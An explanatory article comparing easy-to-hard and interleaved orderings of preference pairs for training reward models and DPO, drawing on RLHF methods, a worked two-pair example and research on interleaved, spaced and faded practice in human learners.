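# Easy-to-hard versus interleaved ordering of preference data for reward models

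## Reward models, preference pairs and the orders they can be shown in

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of AI chatbots use reward models because many of the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or tact, have no formula, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. Developers train the reward model on many such comparisons so that it can score new responses, then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

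A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which is preferred. A training program feeds these pairs to the model a few at a time, usually in random order. One alternative, borrowed from teaching, is to start with pairs where one response is clearly better and leave pairs that are harder to judge for later. A developer can also order pairs by kind of material, either finishing one kind before starting the next or alternating between them. The question is whether these choices change what the reward model learns.

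### Training and using a reward model

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three training steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the language model, called the policy in this step, toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

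A reward model is usually a converted language model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard method, which is to attach a small linear layer to the language model's final internal state so that the model outputs a single number.

The link between scores and labels comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the two scores, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is

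P = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference between the scores is the margin. The probabilities depend only on the margin, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(margin), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

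Each training step raises the margin of the current pair, with the gradient weighted by σ(−margin), the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong answer.

| Margin | Probability of the labelled preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 2 therefore gets about a sixth of the weight of a pair that it ranks wrongly by 1. Order can matter partly because this weight depends on the model's scores when the pair comes up, and those scores depend on all the pairs that came before.

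### Direct preference optimization

Much of the research on ordering preference data does not train a separate reward model at all. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the RLHF objective. That objective is to maximize reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model before preference training. A parameter β sets how strongly departures count against the policy. For any reward function r, the best policy π gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β). Solving this equation for the reward gives

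r(response) = β log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving a margin made up entirely of language-model probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues put this margin into the same loss, −log σ(margin), and trained the language model on it directly. The language model thus carries an implicit reward, which is high for a response that training has made more probable than it was under the reference model. The gradient weight is again σ(−margin).

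Experiments on the order of DPO data are also relevant to reward models, because DPO and reward models use the same loss. But the two are not interchangeable, because a DPO step changes the text the model writes, while a step on a reward model changes only how it scores text written by another model.

### What makes a pair hard

Sorting from easy to hard requires a measure of difficulty, and researchers have used several. The most direct is the labellers' confidence. OpenAI's summarization dataset includes confidence ratings from 1 to 9, which Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used as the ground truth for difficulty in *Curriculum-RLAIF*. *ResponseRank* (2025) compared three signs of confidence on MultiPref, a dataset with detailed records of its annotators. Reward models did better with annotators' own statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" than with random strength rankings, but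 annotators' response times were of little use.

Most datasets have no confidence ratings, so researchers use the gap between the two responses' scores instead. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the ratings that language models had already given to the responses in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of about 61,000 pairs. In roughly half of the pairs, the two ratings differ by less than one point. Lin and colleagues scored their pairs with a large existing reward model and took the absolute difference between the two scores. This difference rose with human confidence, which makes it a reasonable stand-in.

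Other measures depend on the model in training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorts pairs by the margin between the safe and the unsafe response under the base model, so a pair can be easy for one model and hard for another. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues used validation loss. They split the data in half, trained a model on one half, measured its loss on each pair in the other half, and averaged over three such runs. Scoring only unseen pairs matters because a model can memorize a difficult pair and then show a low loss on it. They also recorded the "learned step", the point in training after which a held-out pair keeps a margin above a set threshold. The two measures ranked pairs almost identically, with correlations above 0.92 for each of four language models. Models also learned the pairs in much the same order when Gao and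 colleagues changed the random seed and the training subset, so difficulty is at least partly a property of the pair.

All of these measures describe how hard it is to compare two responses, which is separate from how hard the task is. For example, two long proofs are easy to compare if one has an obvious error, even when the problem is hard. The benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) separates the two kinds of difficulty, with one split by score gap and another by the length and constraints of the task. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between prompt complexity and the distinguishability of the responses was 0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.08 on a second dataset. Sorting by margin therefore does almost nothing to sort the prompts by complexity.

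### Subtle pairs and mislabelled pairs

A preference pair can look hard because the difference between its responses is subtle or because its label is wrong. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) distinguished these cases by training ten reward models on the same dialogue data, each in a different random order, and averaging the ten margins for each pair. A pair of near-identical follow-up questions about a running routine had an average margin of 0.0027, which is consistent with the two being about equally good. A pair about studying for a test had an average of −5.86, meaning that the models on average favored the response labeled as worse, even though they had all trained on that label. About a quarter of the pairs in the dataset had a negative average margin.

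Wang and colleagues then compared the labels in a validation set with GPT-4's judgments. The two agreed on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54% of pairs near zero and 16% of the 500 lowest. Reversing the labels of the lowest fifth of the training data improved the reward model. GPT-4 can be wrong, but such a steep drop in agreement is hard to explain unless many of the lowest pairs are mislabeled.

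Hard pairs are not necessarily mislabelled. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of a different dataset, as ranked by validation loss, performance did not recover. That 40% probably included many pairs that were subtle but correctly labelled, and reversing those creates new errors. Hard pairs do carry more label noise than easy ones, particularly when an AI system supplies the labels. In a pilot study for *VA-Judger* (2026), which concerns generated video with sound, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 hard pairs. People also disagree with each other for good reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to vague prompts or differences in stylistic taste, which relabelling cannot resolve.

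Two "easy to hard" experiments can place the same mislabeled pair at opposite ends of training if they measure difficulty differently. Suppose an annotator mistakenly picks the much worse of two responses. The absolute distance between the scores is large, so sorting by distance treats the pair as easy and puts it near the start. The signed margin is negative and the loss is high, so sorting by either of these puts the pair near the end.

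### The orders

Easy-to-hard order, also called a curriculum, puts the easiest examples first. Hard-to-easy order, or anti-curriculum, reverses this. Blocked order shows all examples of one kind and then all of the next, while interleaved order alternates or mixes the kinds throughout. Shuffled order randomizes the whole dataset, which mixes kinds and difficulty levels.

Sorting by difficulty and mixing topics are separate choices, so a developer can sort a dataset from easy to hard and still mix topics at every level of difficulty. The table shows this for eight pairs, where M means mathematics, C means chat, 1 means easy and 2 means hard. In the blocked column, the difficulty sort applies within each block.

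| Difficulty | Kinds in blocks | Kinds interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | M1 M1 M2 M2 C1 C1 C2 C2 | M1 C1 M1 C1 M2 C2 M2 C2 |
| Hard to easy | M2 M2 M1 M1 C2 C2 C1 C1 | M2 C2 M2 C2 M1 C1 M1 C1 |
| Random | M2 M1 M1 M2 C1 C2 C2 C1 | C2 M1 M2 C1 M1 C1 C2 M2 |

"Easy-to-hard versus interleaved" thus compares a row with a column, which overlap in the top right cell. An ordinary shuffle belongs in the bottom right. A fair test compares cells within one column to measure the effect of sorting, or within one row to measure the effect of interleaving.

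Sorting preference pairs from easy to hard can also partly block them by kind of data, even if the developer doesn't intend it, because some kinds have clearer preferences than others. The reward scores in *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) illustrate this difference. Most pairs in HelpSteer, a general assistant dataset, have scores close together, while code pairs more often have a visible flaw such as a syntax error. If a developer pools the two and sorts from largest margin to smallest, many of the code pairs are likely to come early and most of the HelpSteer pairs late.

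All six cells contain the same eight pairs, because an order effect is a difference between trained models that is due only to the order of the same examples. Many published curricula change more than the order. For instance, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, re-sorted their data by margin at the start of every pass, but also dropped the highest-loss pairs within each batch. Dropping pairs changes the composition of the training set, meaning which examples are in it and in what proportions.

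Preference data can be shuffled by individual pair or by prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled such pairs individually across the dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons. Grouping also reduced the number of separate updates that involved each response, so the improvement was not purely an effect of order.

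### A worked example with two pairs

The smallest case in which order matters has two preference pairs and two features. Suppose a reward model scores a response as a weighted sum of its correctness and length. Both weights start at 0. With a step size of 1, each update adds to them the feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses, multiplied by the gradient weight.

In the easy pair, the chosen response is more correct and longer than the rejected one, with a feature difference of (1, 1). In the hard pair, the chosen response is more correct but somewhat shorter, with a difference of (1, −0.5).

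If the easy pair comes first, its margin is 0 and its gradient weight is 0.50, so the model moves to (0.5, 0.5). The hard pair then has a margin of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and a gradient weight of 0.44, and the model ends at about (0.94, 0.28). If the hard pair comes first, the model moves to (0.5, −0.25). The easy pair then has a margin of 0.25 and a gradient weight of 0.44, and the model ends at about (0.94, 0.19). The final weight on length is therefore about 0.09 larger when the easy pair comes first.

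Both models rank both training pairs correctly, so training accuracy does not reveal the difference between them, but a new pair can. Suppose its chosen response is slightly more correct and much shorter than the rejected one, with a difference of (0.25, −1). The model trained on the easy pair first gives the new pair a margin of −0.05 and ranks it incorrectly, while the other model gives it +0.05 and ranks it correctly.

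The order matters because the pairs overlap. Learning from the first pair raises the margin of the second, so the second gets a smaller update and has less influence on the result. The overlap is the product of the two feature differences, here 1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. If the hard pair is (1, −1) instead, the product is 0, neither pair affects the other's margin, and both orders end at exactly (1, 0). If the hard pair is (1, −2), the product is negative and the effect reverses, because the first update lowers the margin of the second pair, which then gets the larger update. The length weight ends at −0.74 with the easy pair first and −0.38 with the hard pair first. So even in this tiny model, easy-first training does not consistently favour or avoid length.

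Repeated passes over the original two pairs, in the same order each time, do not remove the gap quickly.

| Passes | Gap in the weight on length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.087 |
| 100 | about 0.035 |

The gap grows at first and then shrinks toward zero. In both orders the weight on length approaches 0.46, where the easy pair's upward push balances the hard pair's downward push, while the weight on correctness keeps growing. From the third pass on, both models correctly rank the new pair they had disagreed on. Real training seldom lasts that long. Lambert says that reward models are most commonly trained for a single pass, to avoid overfitting, although Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that eight of their eighteen best models had trained for two.

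Step size matters more than repetition. With steps a tenth as large, the gap after one pass is about a hundred times smaller. The example cannot show how large the effect is in real networks, which have millions or more overlapping features and are trained using optimizers with memory and learning rates that fall over time.

### What "generalizes" can mean

A claim that one order generalizes better than another can refer to at least four different outcomes, including accuracy on new pairs from the same source as the training data and accuracy on harder or less familiar pairs. The second is a stricter test and can give very different results. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark mostly from prompts that no earlier test had used, with one good response among four instead of two. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on its predecessor, partly because a random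 guess is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

A third outcome is which feature the model relies on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, point out that a reward model can choose the right response for a poor reason, such as its length or formatting. Such surface cues often predict the chosen response in the training data. They do in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), so a test on similar data will not expose the model's reliance on them. In the two-pair example, the order changed how much the model relied on length, but this showed only on a pair in which length and correctness conflicted.

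The last measure is the quality of a policy trained on the reward. Researchers usually report it as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Policy quality is only loosely related to the reward model's accuracy. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results on other tasks. With PPO the relation was much weaker. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy. An order that adds a few points of accuracy may therefore make no difference to the policy.

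## Interleaved and spaced practice in students

Researchers who study school mathematics can give two groups of students the same problems in different orders and compare their scores on a later test. Most of these experiments compare blocked with interleaved practice. On a blocked schedule, students might solve a dozen parabola problems right after a lesson on parabolas. On an interleaved schedule, they solve most of those problems in later assignments, mixed with problems on other topics.

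Rohrer and Hartwig (2023), in *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, illustrate the difference between blocked and interleaved practice with a bug that crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north. By the Pythagorean theorem it ends up 25 cm from where it started, but the problem mentions neither a triangle nor a hypotenuse. Students who meet it in a block of Pythagorean problems already know which method to use, while those who meet it in a mixed assignment have to work that out, as they would in an exam. Textbooks give students little practice at choosing a method. In six popular American seventh-grade textbooks (age 12 to 13), students can solve between 55% and 86% of the problems by repeating the method they have just used.

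### Classroom experiments in mathematics

In an early experiment, reported in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught college students to find the volumes of four obscure solids. One group practiced one type of problem at a time (blocked), and the other practiced the types in random order (interleaved). Both groups had two practice sessions a week apart and took a test one week after the second. According to Psychology in Action's *Desirable Difficulties in Math Teaching*, the interleaved group did worse in both practice sessions but scored 63% on the test, compared with 20% for the blocked group.

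Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess (2014), in *The Benefit of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, compared interleaved and blocked practice in eight seventh-grade classes at a public school in Tampa, Florida. Over nine weeks, the students completed ten assignments that included twelve problems of each of four kinds: solving linear equations, graphing them, finding slopes and solving word problems with proportions. Each class blocked two of the kinds, with all twelve problems in one assignment, and interleaved the other two, with four problems in one assignment and eight in later ones. Half of the classes interleaved the two kinds that the other half blocked. Two weeks after the last assignment, 140 students took a surprise test of new problems. They scored 72% on the kinds they had interleaved and 38% on the kinds they had blocked.

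Practice on a kind of problem also ended closer to the test when it was interleaved, which could have helped students remember it. But the gains were bigger for the two kinds that the course introduced late (1.00 and 1.27 standard deviations) than for the two introduced early (0.72 and 0.45). A simple advantage of recent practice should have produced the opposite pattern, because the difference in delay was largest for the kinds introduced early.

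Another experiment with seventh graders, on graphs and slope, varied the delay before the test. After one day, students scored 80% with interleaved practice and 64% with blocked practice, according to American Educator's *Interleaving in Math* (2020). The gap was 0.42 standard deviations after one day and 0.79 after 30 days, according to Brunmair and Richter's *Similarity matters* (2019).

Rohrer's largest experiment was a randomized trial that compared mostly interleaved with mostly blocked practice in 54 seventh-grade classes, with 787 students and 14 teachers. *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, the project record kept by its funder, the Institute of Education Sciences, confirms that both groups worked the same problems and that only the order differed. Practice lasted 103 days. Ten days later both groups completed the same interleaved review, and 33 days after that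 they took a surprise test. The interleaved classes averaged 61% and the blocked classes 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations. Because the review gave the blocked group some interleaved practice, the trial may understate the difference between purely interleaved and purely blocked practice. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that grades education research, gave the trial its top rating in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), partly because few classes dropped out.

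| Problems | Learners | Delay before test | Blocked | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes of solids | College students | 1 week | 20% | 63% |
| Equations, graphs, slopes, proportions | 8 seventh-grade classes | 2 weeks | 38% | 72% |
| Graphs and slope | Seventh graders | 1 day | 64% | 80% |
| Mostly basic algebra | 54 seventh-grade classes | 1 month | 38% | 61% |

All four experiments come from the same research group, which also wrote the test for the 54-class trial.

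### Performance during practice and later learning

In Rohrer and Taylor's experiment, the schedule that produced better results during practice led to worse results later. In *The Myth that Blocking One's Study or Practice by Topic or Skill Enhances Learning*, Bjork and Bjork (2019) explain such results by distinguishing performance from learning. Performance is how well people do during practice, and learning is what they can still do later or in a new setting. Robert Bjork calls a condition that makes practice harder but improves later retention or transfer a "desirable difficulty".

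In the classic demonstration, by John Shea and Robyn Morgan in 1979, participants had to grab a tennis ball, knock over three of six hinged barriers in a set order and put the ball in a slot, as fast as they could. They practiced three patterns 18 times each, either one pattern at a time (blocked) or in random order (interleaved). The blocked group was faster throughout practice. But ten days later, the interleaved group was much faster on a test that mixed the patterns, and slightly faster even on a test that blocked them.

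A test at the end of practice can thus favor the worse schedule, particularly if it follows the same order as the practice. Someone who has just done a movement ten times finds the eleventh easier, so a high score at that point partly reflects the recent repetition. That advantage is gone after other tasks or a break of several days.

Learners make the same mistake when they judge their own progress. Dominic Simon and Robert Bjork taught people three keystroke patterns, each with its own target time, and asked them during practice to predict how close they would come to the target the next day. People who practiced in blocks did better than the interleaved group on the first day and expected their performance to last, but they did worse on the second. The interleaved group's predictions were much more accurate.

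Kornell and Bjork's 2008 experiment on painting styles gives the best-known figures on this preference. Participants studied six landscapes by each of twelve artists, half of the artists in blocks and half interleaved, and then had to name the artist of each new picture in a series. On this test, 78% of participants did better with the interleaved artists, but when asked afterward, 78% said blocking had helped them at least as much as interleaving.

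Explaining the result to people does little to change their minds. In a later study, Bjork, Bjork and Veronica Yan told participants beforehand that 90% of people do better with interleaving, and 60% still rated blocking as good as interleaving or better. Other participants saw their own scores. Of the 45 who had done better on the interleaved artists, 58% said the reason was that those artists were easier. Of the 20 who had done better on the blocked artists, 80% said the reason was the schedule. Blocking makes it easy to notice how one artist's paintings resemble each other, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of learning.

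A developer could make a similar mistake with a reward model. If training covers all the code pairs before any chat pairs, accuracy on the next few code pairs will look good near the end of the code portion, but it poorly predicts how well the finished model will rank a mixture of both. A fair comparison of orders tests every model on the same held-out pairs after training ends.

A test does not always need a long delay to show which practice schedule is better. Across many experiments, Brunmair and Richter compared tests held within 20 minutes of practice with later ones and found that the advantage of interleaving did not depend reliably on the delay. A test soon after practice can be informative if it mixes the categories, which removes the help that blocking gives.

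### Which materials benefit

Brunmair and Richter's meta-analysis combined 238 effect sizes from 59 studies with 8,466 participants. It covered experiments in which people learn categories from examples, such as an artist's style from paintings or a type of problem from worked cases. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive g here means interleaving did better.

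| Material | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Photographs of natural objects and faces | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| Words | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.14 |
| All materials | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |

Yan, Sana and Carvalho calculate in *No Simple Solutions to Complex Problems* that the overall g of 0.42 is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. Brunmair and Richter found no significant effect for explanatory texts. One experiment with such texts interleaved one on the immune system with one on female reproduction, two topics that few readers would confuse.

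The effect of interleaving varies widely. About 77% of the variance in the results reflects real differences between samples, and the standard deviation of these differences is about 0.45, slightly more than the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, blocking would work better than interleaving in roughly one setting in six overall and about one in four for mathematics. Brunmair and Richter are reluctant to recommend interleaving for mathematics, despite the large gains in Rohrer's classrooms.

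The average may also be somewhat too high. A standard correction for unpublished negative results lowered it from 0.42 to 0.29. But when Brunmair and Richter applied the correction to each type of material separately, only the studies with artificial pictures showed signs of missing results. Pooling studies of materials with different effects and sample sizes can produce the same statistical pattern as publication bias, so the lower figure is uncertain.

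Five raters judged how similar the items were in each set of materials, to find out what predicts when interleaving helps. Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled one another, as with painters who worked in related styles, and less when the items within a category were alike. The usual explanation is that alternating between categories draws attention to the differences between them, while blocking draws attention to what the members of one category share. If so, interleaving should work best when categories are hard to tell apart, and blocking when it is hard to see what the members of a category have in common.

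This account fits the result for similarity between categories well, but the result for similarity within categories less well. The common feature of dissimilar members is hard to spot, so blocking should have worked best for categories with such members, yet in the meta-analysis interleaving had the largest advantage there. The effect of within-category similarity also weakened when the analysis took the type of material into account.

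Individual experiments show more clearly when blocking beats interleaving. Kornell and Bjork asked people to find the one word that completes a series such as "___ cracker, ___ wood, ___ truck" (the answer is "fire"). People could hardly solve the puzzles when the clues for different answers alternated, and blocking led to better recall. Blocking also helped in another study, where participants had to learn concepts such as "is loud" or "lives underground" from lists of words. Yan and colleagues give a classroom example. Fruit ripening, childbirth and blood clotting are all positive feedback loops, but they look so different that students struggle to see the connection, so studying them together helps. In contrast, students confuse adding fractions with multiplying them, so they benefit from alternating between the two.

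A set of problems can also be interleaved in one respect and blocked in another. Martina Rau and colleagues sorted fraction exercises by task, such as identifying or comparing fractions, and by diagram, such as circles or number lines. Fifth and sixth graders learned more when the tasks alternated than when the diagrams did. Similarly, a benefit from mixing topics in preference data may not extend to mixing difficulty levels.

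Blocked and interleaved practice can also be combined. In an experiment with the painting task, starting in blocks and then switching to interleaving worked better than blocking throughout and about as well as interleaving throughout. Rohrer and Hartwig recommend a few blocked problems when students first meet a new skill, and suggest that weaker students may need more.

### Replications and results outside the laboratory

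The effect was much smaller in a larger successor to the 54-class trial. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results for 813 sixth and seventh graders in 51 classes, across 15 schools and eight districts. The students practiced on a digital platform, ASSISTments, for a full school year and took a test four weeks after the last assignment. One of the researchers from the 54-class trial helped write the test. The interleaved classes scored higher, with a g of 0.18, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

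The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.37, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none, but not with an effect of 0.83. The new study covered many districts instead of one, had students work on screens, and ran the program for twice as long, but it kept the features that its designers considered essential, including mixed problem types, spacing and correction of mistakes. The estimate could still change because a third group of students has yet to be added. For now, 0.18 is a better guide than 0.83 to what interleaving achieves when many schools adopt it.

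Research on motor skills, which borrowed the idea of interleaving from work on verbal learning, shows a similar split. Researchers in this field call the disruption from switching between tasks "contextual interference". *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) combined 54 studies and found that interleaved practice helps people retain movements. A companion review of 34 studies, *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024), found a medium benefit of 0.55 standard deviations when people applied a skill in a new situation.

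The evidence from sports is much weaker. Ammar, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Contextual Interference Learning*, reviewed 36 studies of sports and physical education. Between the start of practice and the delayed test, performance improved by 24.6% with interleaved practice and 21.9% with blocked practice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interleaving did not noticeably hurt performance during practice either. Only 37 of 183 outcomes matched the expected pattern in either short-term or lasting gains.

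Much of the disagreement may come from which studies each review included. Ammar and colleagues left out studies of only fine motor skills, which is how they classify Shea and Morgan's barrier task, while Czyż and colleagues' review of transfer included both laboratory and applied experiments. Ammar and colleagues also measured improvement from a test before practice, whereas most earlier work compared only the two groups' final scores.

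### Spacing and forgetting

Interleaving usually spreads practice over time as well as mixing topics. If students solve their parabola problems across ten assignments instead of one, days or weeks pass between one and the next. These gaps improve memory even without mixing, which psychologists call the spacing effect.

In their 2007 paper, Rohrer and Taylor tested spacing separately by teaching college students a single kind of problem and having them practice it either in one session or over several. The spaced group did much better a week later. In a similar experiment of theirs a year earlier, the two schedules produced no significant difference after one week, but the spaced group was well ahead after four. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) reviewed 317 experiments and found that the best gap between sessions gets longer as the delay before the test increases.

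The most thorough estimate for mathematics comes from *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025), which combined 27 studies and found a g of 0.28 in favor of spacing, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.38. An earlier meta-analysis across many subjects had found 0.46. In mathematics, the effect was 0.43 when researchers taught a single skill in isolation and 0.24 when they built spacing into a course, although this difference was not statistically significant. Spaced courses also mix topics, since old problems appear beside new ones, so the 0.24 includes any effect of interleaving.

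One explanation for the benefit of spacing is that students forget some of what they have learned between sessions, and having to recall it appears to strengthen the memory. Students have nothing to recall if the next problem follows immediately, and they may no longer connect it with their earlier work if it comes too late. Yan and colleagues therefore advise teachers to return to a topic when recalling it is difficult but still possible. Other explanations are that people pay less attention to immediate repetitions, and that studying at different times links a memory to more varied surroundings. Murray and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

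A week's break would have no effect on a reward model, because its weights don't change between training steps. It forgets earlier material only when updates on other data overwrite it. The only way to space pairs of one kind in a training run is to put other pairs between them, and any benefit would have to come from the updates on those other pairs.

In people, researchers can separate the effects of interleaving and spacing by holding spacing constant. Taylor and Rohrer (2010), in *The Effect of Interleaving Practice*, did this with fourth graders learning to calculate the numbers of faces, edges, corners and angles of a prism. One group practiced in blocks and the other interleaved, with the same spacing. Interleaving lowered scores during practice, but a day later the interleaved group scored 77% and the blocked group 38%. So large a gap makes it unlikely that spacing accounts for the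 whole benefit in mathematics.

With pictures, extra time between items can impair learning. Sean Kang and Harold Pashler found that pauses between paintings didn't help blocked learners and made interleaving less effective. Brunmair and Richter saw the same tendency in a small set of 17 results. Interleaving had a g of 0.73 when items followed each other directly, and a nonsignificant 0.22 with pauses of 10 to 30 seconds. So pauses between neighboring items from different categories can hurt learning, even though spacing out the members of a category can help.

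### Why interleaving might work

Kang and Pashler propose that interleaving helps because it lets learners compare neighboring items. When a Monet follows a Pissarro, the viewer can notice what distinguishes them, and a pause makes the comparison harder. This explains why pauses do harm and why the gains are larger with similar categories. It explains less well the results of the eight-class experiment in Tampa, where the four kinds of problem looked nothing alike. Rohrer and colleagues found that only 4.4% of the 756 wrong answers on that test contained any step from a method for a different kind of problem, and the rate was about the same for both schedules.

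The comparison account also applies poorly to reward models. A person looking at a painting can remember the previous one, but a reward model scores each response without access to earlier pairs. Those pairs affect the score only by changing the model's weights during training. Two neighboring pairs can have a more direct joint effect if they are in the same training step, because the update averages their gradients.

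Timothy Lee and Richard Magill proposed a second account, for motor skills, based on retrieval. Someone who repeats a movement can keep the plan for it in mind, whereas someone who switches between movements has to rebuild the plan each time, and so practices what a later test requires. This account explains why interleaved practice is slow and why its benefits last. It overlaps with the explanation of spacing, since both depend on partial forgetting. In mathematics, direct evidence for the benefits of retrieval is limited. Murray and colleagues found only seven studies that compared testing students with letting them restudy. The average gain from testing was 0.18, with a confidence interval that included zero.

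Rohrer (2009) argues in *The Effects of Spacing and Mixing Practice Problems* that spacing helps students remember a procedure, while interleaving gives them practice in choosing the right procedure for each problem. Taylor and Rohrer's experiment with prisms supports this. Most of the blocked group's mistakes came from using a formula that fitted one of the other questions, such as the formula for edges when the question was about faces. When the researchers told the children which formula to use, both groups scored close to the maximum, so the blocked group had learned the formulas but not when to apply them.

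The Tampa results suggest a broader version of the idea. Students seldom confused one kind of problem with another, but they may still have failed to link each kind with its method. A student who solves twelve slope problems in a row can apply the formula every time without noticing the word "slope". Rohrer and colleagues compare this to learning the Spanish word for dog by writing "dog" over and over. But the evidence is indirect, because the raters could not identify the method behind half of the wrong answers, and another 46% came from the right method carried out incorrectly.

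The account about choosing a method has the clearest parallel in a reward model. Suppose that longer responses are usually better in one kind of data and usually worse in another. During a long block of the first kind, a general preference for length lowers the loss. In interleaved training, pairs of the second kind penalize that preference from the start, so the updates favor features that distinguish the two kinds of data. Whether real reward models behave this way depends on how much the two kinds share and how completely later training corrects what the model learned from an early block.

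## Easy-first and blocked training compared in people and networks

The classroom experiments varied the order of topics. Psychologists have tested easy-to-hard order mostly in category learning, where people sort items into two groups and find out after each answer whether it was right. Category learning is more like training a reward model than a mathematics lesson is, because the learner usually has to work out which features matter from the labels alone.

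### Starting with exaggerated examples

Psychologists use the term fading for training that exaggerates a distinction at first, to make it easy, and then shrinks the difference. Pashler and Mozer, in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, tested it on university students in seven experiments. In the first, students judged whether a tone lasted more or less than half a second. The fading group began with tones of 600 and 400 milliseconds. The gap narrowed after three correct answers in a row and widened after each mistake. The comparison group practiced only on tones of 530 and 470 milliseconds, the lengths used in both groups' final test. After 480 practice trials, the fading group scored 67.8% and the comparison group 66.1%, not a significant difference. In two further experiments, fading did not help with line lengths either.

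Fading, or moving from easy examples to hard ones, helped a great deal when students had to discover for themselves which feature mattered. Pashler and Mozer drew cartoon demons that varied in horn height, eye size, brightness and whether they had a nose. Only horn height separated the "Old World" demons from the "New World" ones. On newly drawn demons, the fading group scored 69%, while students who had practiced only on hard examples scored 49%, no better than guessing. With a larger difference in horn height, the scores were 97.8% and 67.1%.

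In another version, the researchers told both groups halfway through practice that horn height was the relevant feature. Fading then no longer gave an advantage, which suggests that it had helped students find the feature but had done little to sharpen their perception of it. Fading also helped with color saturation, which most people find hard to name, but the fading group's accuracy fell from 68% to 57% during the test.

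These experiments changed both the order and the composition of the practice set, because the fading group practiced on easy items that the comparison group never saw. There was no third group that practiced on the fading group's items in random order, which would have separated the two effects. Pashler and Mozer suggest that an occasional exaggerated example among hard ones might work best.

A simple scoring model shows how exaggerated examples could help at any point in training. In the two-pair example, the first update changes each weight by half the difference in that feature. Doubling the difference in the relevant feature doubles the change to its weight, while the changes to irrelevant weights stay the same size and tend to cancel out over many examples. But this only works if the easy examples exaggerate the relevant feature. In an easy preference pair, the better response may also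 be longer and more neatly formatted, in which case the update also increases the weights on length and formatting.

### Easy-first against hard-first and random order

*Initial training with difficult items facilitates information integration* (Spiering and Ashby, 2008) compared easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. The three orders were equally effective when people could work out the categories by explicit reasoning. When the rule was hard to put into words, people who began with the hardest items did much better than the other two groups.

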